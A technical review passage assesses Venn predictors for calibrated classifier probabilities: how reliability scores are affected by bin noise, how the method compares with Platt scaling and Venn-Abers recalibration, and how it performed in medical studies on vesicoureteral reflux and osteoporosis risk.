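On cross-entropy, all five Venn predictors did worse than the network on two datasets, by 3% to 9% on Ecoli and by 3% to 7% on vehicles. This is probably because a Venn predictor gives similar probabilities to every example in a category. Suppose a category contains 50 examples that a network correctly puts at 0.99 and 50 that it correctly puts at 0.81. A Venn predictor gives them all about 0.90, which is calibrated but less informative. With two classes, this raises the expected Brier score by about 10% and the expected cross-entropy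 by about 20%. Better calibration can therefore offset the increase in Brier score without fully offsetting the increase in cross-entropy.

### How much of the reliability score is noise?

Papadopoulos treated the reliability score as the most important of the four measures, and it improved the most. On three datasets, the Venn predictors' scores were 24% to 55% lower than the network's, but on Ecoli there was almost no difference.

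To compute the score, he sorted all the output probabilities, one per class for each test example, into $K$ bins:

$$\text{REL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k\,(r_k-\phi_k)^2.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of outputs in bin $k$, $r_k$ is a typical probability for that bin, and $\phi_k$ is the fraction of its outputs that were for the true class. $N$ is the total number of outputs. The paper defines $N$ as the number of examples, but the reported scores are too small to fit that definition. Papadopoulos used 100 bins for the three smaller datasets and 200 for vehicles.

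The 150 predictions for the teaching assistants produce only 450 outputs, an average of between four and five per bin, so $\phi_k$ can be far from $r_k$ by chance. This means even a perfectly calibrated predictor will score above zero.

How far above can be estimated. If the outputs in a bin are calibrated, the variance of $\phi_k$ is $r_k(1-r_k)/n_k$. The formula multiplies this by $n_k$, so each filled bin adds about $r_k(1-r_k)$ to the sum, however many outputs it contains. The average of $r(1-r)$ between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so a perfectly calibrated predictor that fills every bin scores about $K/(6N)$:

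| Dataset | Outputs | Perfect calibration, all bins filled | Network | Venn predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | 450 | 0.037 | 0.0475 | 0.0215–0.0335 |
| Glass | 1,260 | 0.013 | 0.0172 | 0.0089–0.0124 |
| Ecoli | 2,720 | 0.006 | 0.0061 | 0.0059–0.0061 |
| Vehicles | 3,400 | 0.010 | 0.0139 | 0.0086–0.0106 |

On this estimate, noise could account for at least 70% of the network's score on every dataset, and for all of it on Ecoli. Most of the Venn predictors scored below the level for perfect calibration, which suggests that they filled fewer bins. This is expected, because they give similar probabilities to examples in the same category. Part of their advantage therefore comes from giving fewer distinct values.

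A predictor that gave every teaching assistant the overall class frequencies would fill at most three bins and score below 0.002, far better than any method in the table, but its probabilities would give the user no information about individual cases. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, such a model had the best average rank of 21 models on a similar measure of calibration.

This new, rough estimate assumes bins of equal width, at least one output in every bin and independent outcomes. On easy datasets a network's outputs cluster near 0 and 1, so some bins were probably empty and the noise was lower than the table suggests. The test sets also overlap, so the outcomes are not independent. The estimate does not affect the on-line p-values or the Brier scores, which do not use bins. The on-line test therefore remains the best evidence that the networks were overconfident, but the size of the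 improvement in calibration is uncertain.

### Comparisons with recalibration

The 2013 paper compared Venn predictors only with the network's raw probabilities, although two well-known methods for correcting a classifier's probabilities already existed. Platt scaling, from 1999, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. Isotonic regression, which also underlies Venn-Abers predictors, fits a step function. Both take much less computation than retraining a network for every trial label, so in practice it matters whether Venn prediction does better than they do.

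Lamprou compared them using support vector machines. His on-line tests gave these results for Platt scaling and the two kinds of Venn predictor:

| Dataset | Method | Average stated probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Platt | 93.2% | 90.6% |
| | inductive Venn | 88.4–90.1% | 89.7% |
| | transductive Venn | 88.6–96.4% | 93.1% |
| Wine | Platt | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| | inductive Venn | 48.8–50.1% | 48.6% |
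| | transductive Venn | 19.3–88.9% | 47.8% |
| Emails | Platt | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| | inductive Venn | 86.8–87.2% | 86.5% |
| | transductive Venn | 80.0–81.4% | 81.5% |

Platt scaling was overconfident on all three datasets, by 11 percentage points on the wine dataset. The inductive Venn predictor's accuracy was never more than 0.3 points outside its probability interval. But only the inductive Venn predictor had separate calibration examples, as in Lamprou's test of isotonic regression. Platt scaling was also more accurate than both Venn predictors on the wine and email datasets.

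Johansson, Löfström and Boström (2021), in *Calibrating Multi-Class Models*, made a fairer comparison. They gave Platt scaling and Venn-Abers the same separate calibration set, a third of the training data, and tested both on 20 datasets, including all four from the 2013 paper. The classifiers were single decision trees, random forests and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. These are the average expected calibration errors:

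| Classifier | No correction | Platt scaling | Venn-Abers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trees | 0.140 | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Random forests | 0.071 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Boosted trees | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

Correcting the probabilities made a large difference, but it mattered very little which method was used. The Venn-Abers intervals were not a sure guide to accuracy, since for single trees the accuracy fell outside the average interval on 8 of the 20 datasets.

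In their results on the teaching assistants, setting aside a third of the small dataset for recalibration left only about 45 examples for that step, and the random forest's accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Its calibration error also rose, from 0.052 to 0.078 with Platt scaling and 0.062 with Venn-Abers. A transductive Venn predictor avoids this problem by using every example for both training and counting, which may be the best reason to use it on small datasets.

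The choice of classifier can matter more than any of this. The uncorrected random forest was 69% accurate on the teaching assistant data and 79% on glass, compared with 53% and 60% for the best of Papadopoulos's Venn predictors. His predictors were more accurate on Ecoli and vehicles, by 2 and 7 percentage points. The two studies split the data differently, but that is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

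The 2021 comparison left out neural networks, but Manokhin (2017) included them, along with logistic regression and support vector machines. According to Johansson and colleagues, Manokhin found that Venn-Abers generally gave better calibrated probabilities than either Platt scaling or no correction.

The largest recent comparison, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), covers 21 classifiers on two-class problems, including several modern neural networks. Venn-Abers reduced cross-entropy by 14.2% on average. Beta calibration, a more flexible relative of Platt scaling, reduced it by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression slightly increased it. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of cases compared with 63% for Venn-Abers, but Venn-Abers was less likely to make the probabilities much worse. Venn-Abers also more than doubled the average computing time for predictions.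 These results support Venn-Abers as a good default, though beta calibration is nearly as good and faster.

### Are ordinary networks still overconfident?

Venn prediction has more to offer if ordinary networks are badly calibrated, and studies have disagreed about whether they are. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana reported that networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Johansson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Johansson and Gabrielsson as showing that traditional networks often do not. The on-line results from 2013 fit the later finding, but they come from very small networks trained on a few hundred examples.

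Early studies found that deep networks that classify images were systematically overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) then found that the newest models of the time were among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three more recent designs were underconfident on images like those they had trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

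A simple correction called temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error from 0.094 to 0.016. It divides a network's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. But for EVA, another recent network, it increased the error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption. The correction removed an underconfidence that had partly made up for the network's lower accuracy on these images. A Venn predictor could fail in the same way, since its frequencies also come from familiar data.

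Hekler and colleagues also tested networks on four sets of medical images, where calibration depended more on the type of network than on its age. Convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, were consistently better calibrated than transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another.

Transformers that process text have also given overconfident or extreme probabilities. Giovannotti (2022), in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, tested four of them on four two-class tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Their calibration errors ranged from 4% to 13%. Venn-Abers reduced these to between 0.4% and 3.4%, but typically lowered classification performance by about one percentage point. The models, which include BERT and RoBERTa, are now old, and the main results compare Venn-Abers only with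 uncorrected probabilities.

The 2013 datasets were tables of measurements, and the most relevant recent evidence for such data is again in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*. Without correction, a multilayer perceptron, the general type of network Papadopoulos used, tended to have a worse cross-entropy than a model that always predicts the class frequencies. The best model was TabICL, a large network trained in advance on many tables so that it can classify new ones without further training. It seldom gained from any correction, perhaps partly because the calibration set left fewer examples for training.

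## How did the method do on medical data?

In the first test of the neural network version, Papadopoulos (2011) ran its two-class form on two medical datasets. He reported in *Reliable Probabilistic Prediction for Medical Decision Support* that its probabilities were more reliable than the network's own. The datasets were probably public collections on breast biopsies and the onset of diabetes, since the paper cites the studies behind both. His later study with George Anastassopoulos, on a urinary disorder in children, is a better test of whether the method could help a doctor make decisions.

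### Vesicoureteral reflux

In vesicoureteral reflux, urine flows backwards from the bladder towards the kidneys. The disorder makes urinary infections more likely and gives bacteria a route to the kidneys, so doctors look for it in young children who have had such an infection. The main test is an X-ray called a voiding cystourethrogram, which is painful and exposes the child to radiation. Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos tried to estimate each child's risk from information the hospital already collected.

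Their data came from Alexandroupolis University Hospital in Greece and covered 162 children with urinary infections, 30 of whom had reflux. The records held 19 kinds of information, including symptoms, blood tests and ultrasound findings, which became 34 inputs after coding. That is a lot for 162 children, so they used automatic feature selection to pick the most useful. One technique chose five inputs: the haematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), two results on which antibiotics worked against the bacteria, the ultrasound result, and the attending clinicians' assessment of risk. Two other techniques agreed on a set of seven, which mostly gave worse results. Since the clinicians' assessment is one of the five inputs, the results don't show how well the predictor would do without it.

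Only 18.5% of the children had reflux, and a network trained on such uneven data can do well by mostly ignoring the rarer class. Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos tried two remedies:

- *Oversampling* copies randomly chosen children with reflux until the two classes are equal in size. A typical training set had about 27 children with reflux and 119 without, so this added about 92 copies.
- *Undersampling* keeps all the children with reflux and a random selection of the others, equal in number. This leaves only about 54 children to train on.

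The Venn predictor used the resampled data only to train the network. It then counted labels among the original children, each counted once.

The method predicted reflux whenever the mean probability was above 0.1852, the share of children in the dataset who had reflux. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have missed many children whose risk was well above average but below 0.5.

For the batch test, Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos ran ten-fold cross-validation ten times, with a different division of the children each time, and averaged the results. In the table, *sensitivity* is the share of children with reflux whom the method identified, and *specificity* is the share of the others whom it correctly cleared. The Brier score here counts only the probability of reflux. These are the results with the five inputs:

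| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn, no resampling | 64.33% | 84.17% | 0.1165 | 0.0019 |
| Venn, oversampling | 75.67% | 84.09% | 0.0988 | 0.0041 |
| Network, oversampling | 70.33% | 85.83% | 0.1309 | 0.0350 |
| Venn, undersampling | 72.33% | 79.17% | 0.1130 | 0.0039 |
| Network, undersampling | 61.33% | 83.03% | 0.1750 | 0.0569 |

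With oversampling, the two methods were about equally good at classifying children. The Venn predictor found about 23 of the 30 children with reflux and raised 21 false alarms, while the network found 21 with 19 false alarms. A sensitivity measured on 30 children has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The difference in the probabilities is larger. Predicting the base rate of 18.5% for every child would produce a Brier score of 0.1852 × 0.8148, or about 0.151. The oversampled Venn predictor's score is 35% below that, while the oversampled network's is only 13% below. The undersampled network did worse than the base rate.

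Both methods found more of the children with reflux than the best earlier system for the same data, which was a different kind of neural network. That system was 96.3% accurate on a single test set containing a fifth of the children, but it found only 53% of those with reflux in the repeated cross-validation, which shows how misleading one small test set can be.

### The on-line test

In the on-line test, Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos started with data on five children and made predictions for the other 157 in turn, using oversampling. They ran the Venn predictor with both sets of inputs, 5 and 100 hidden units, and 2, 6 and 10 categories. The cumulative errors stayed between the bounds in all twelve combinations.

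The intervals widened with the weaker set of inputs, with the larger network and with more categories. In the last two cases, users can take the extra width as a sign that the network is too flexible, or the categories too small, for so few children.

The ordinary network gave no such warning and made many more errors than its probabilities implied. With five hidden units, the p-values were 0.000019 for the better inputs and 0.00017 for the weaker ones. With 100 units, they were much smaller.

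### Was the comparison fair?

The objections that follow are fresh observations, based on how Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos describe their method.

Balanced training distorts the network's own probabilities. A network that trains on equal numbers of children with and without reflux learns probabilities for a population in which half the children have it. If $q$ is a perfectly calibrated output for that population, the matching probability $p$ for the hospital's actual patients is given by

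$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{30}{132}.$$

An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a real risk of 0.185, and an output of 0.8 to a risk of 0.48. The Venn predictor avoids this distortion because it counts labels among the original children.

The distortion could account for the network's entire reliability score. A network that learned nothing from balanced data would give every child a probability of about 0.5, for a reliability score of $(0.5-0.185)^2$, or about 0.099. The oversampled network scored 0.0350. For a fair comparison, the study needed an ordinary network trained without resampling, or one whose outputs were adjusted with the formula above, which takes no extra training. It included neither, so it is unclear how much of the Venn predictor's advantage comes from Venn prediction and how much from undoing the resampling.

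The network's overconfidence in the on-line test is harder to attribute to balanced training, and was probably real. Balanced training makes a network too sure that reflux is present and not sure enough that it is absent, but these two mistakes cancel out in the total number of expected errors if the network recognises both groups equally well. Oversampling may still have contributed to the overconfidence. If Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos set aside the validation examples after copying, some children were in both the validation set and the part used for fitting. The network could then memorise those children without the validation error rising, so early stopping would end training too late.

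The printed algorithm also fails to meet a condition of the calibration guarantee. The theorem requires the new child to be treated like the others, but the algorithm resamples the old children first and adds the new child afterwards. Under the trial label "reflux", the new child appears once in the oversampled training set, while each of the other children with reflux appears 4.4 times on average. The network will tend to fit the repeated children more closely and give them higher outputs. In the category with the highest outputs, reflux may then be more common among the old children than among new ones. With undersampling, the new child is always in the training set, but most of the old children without reflux are left out.

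Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the algorithm as printed. A simple fix is to add the new child before resampling, and to resample separately for each trial label. The error may well be small, since the on-line bounds held in every run, but wide bounds would hold even with a small error.

Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos describe feature selection as part of preparing the data, before any cross-validation, and do not mention repeating it within each training set. They therefore seem to have chosen the inputs using all 162 children, including the ones they later tested on, which can make the results look better than they should when there are 34 candidate inputs. Even if all 34 were irrelevant and independent of one another, the best of them would typically have a correlation of nearly 0.2 with the diagnosis by chance. Both methods used the same inputs, so this affects the comparison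 between them less than it affects the absolute figures, which a doctor would rely on.

### The case for clinical use

Papadopoulos and Anastassopoulos believe their predictor can be used in practice to help decide which children need the X-ray test. It requires no specialised tests beyond those the hospital already performs. They argue that a doctor could recognise uncertain cases by their wide bounds or by probabilities near 0.5. When both bounds are near 0, they say, the doctor could skip the X-ray "with rather high certainty". But they list clinical assessment and a bigger dataset as the main future work, and say that more data would allow "more definite conclusions".

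The results support their caution more than their confidence. If doctors had skipped the X-ray for every child whom the oversampled Venn predictor classified as negative, about 118 of the 162 children would have avoided it, but 7 of the 30 with reflux would have gone undetected. The proposal is more careful because it applies only to children with bounds near 0. But the study doesn't report the figures a doctor would need most, which are how many children had such bounds and how many of those had reflux.

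Narrow bounds near 0 can also be less reassuring than they look. Suppose a category contains 40 earlier children, none of whom had reflux. If a new child joins them under both trial labels, the interval runs from 0 to 1/41, or 2.4%. But if the true rate in such a group were 7%, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 40 children had reflux. With only 30 positive cases in the whole dataset, the study can't rule out a risk of that size.

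Since then, the alternative to the X-ray has also improved. Damasio (2022) still describes the X-ray as the gold standard, but notes that European guidance from 2021 added an ultrasound test with a contrast agent as an option. According to the radiology reference site Radiopaedia, recent evidence shows that this test performs comparably to the X-ray without the radiation. Where it is available, radiation is no longer a strong reason to rely on a prediction instead. Doctors still have to fill the child's bladder, usually through a catheter, so there is still a reason to avoid unnecessary tests.

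### Osteoporosis

In *Osteoporosis Risk Assessment with Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Outputs*, Lambrou, Papadopoulos and Gammerman (2013) similarly estimated a patient's risk of osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, before a bone density scan. They collected data from clinics in Cyprus, where patients who had already had at least one scan filled in a 68-item questionnaire on matters such as age, weight, smoking, past fractures and medication. Patients were classed as at risk if the scan showed a spinal bone density more than one standard deviation below the average for healthy young adults, and as normal otherwise. This is a broad definition of risk, since the threshold for osteoporosis itself is 2.5 standard deviations. Lamprou gives the fullest account of the results.

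Most of the reported accuracies are exact fractions of 389, which suggests that there were about 389 patients. The reported true and false positive rates imply that the two classes made up roughly 45% and 55% of them. Always guessing the larger class would be right about 55% of the time, and predicting the class frequencies for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.495, summed over both classes.

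These are the cross-validation results for the neural network versions, first with all the items and then without the osteoporosis drugs:

| Items | Method | Accuracy | Average interval | Width (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | transductive | 67.2% | 66.0–70.2% | 4.2 | 0.431 |
| All | inductive | 62.5% | 57.2–58.6% | 1.4 | 0.472 |
| Without drugs | transductive | 61.6% | 48.6–82.2% | 33.6 | 0.466 |
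| Without drugs | inductive | 56.6% | 59.0–60.5% | 1.5 | 0.478 |

With all the items, the inductive network's accuracy was 62.5%, well above the 58.6% upper bound of its average interval, although Lamprou states that it is within the interval. In the on-line test, the network's accuracy fell slightly below the lower bound. Lamprou suggests this happened because the test began with no training or calibration examples.

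Lamprou also tested the two methods on inputs chosen by five feature selection techniques, making seven sets of inputs in all. The transductive network's accuracy was inside its average interval for six of the seven sets, and the inductive network's for only one. The inductive network's accuracy was above the interval for three sets and below it for three. One would expect such misses, as with the coin, because the accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points and the inductive intervals are less than 2 points wide.

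The rows without drugs matter most for the study's purpose. Someone who already takes a drug for osteoporosis has usually been diagnosed, so the full questionnaire partly reveals the answer. After discussions with the doctors on the project, Lamprou removed eight such drugs from the inputs. The list of removed items does not include "history of osteoporosis" or "treatment of osteoporosis", so the remaining inputs may still have hinted at the diagnosis. Even so, the inductive network's accuracy dropped to 56.6%, barely better than always guessing the larger class. The transductive network reached 61.6%, but its average interval ran from about 49% to 82%. Lambrou, Papadopoulos and Gammerman concluded that their probabilities may be practical for physicians and worthy of their trust. Even if the intervals are trustworthy, ones this wide would seldom give a doctor enough reason to skip the scan.
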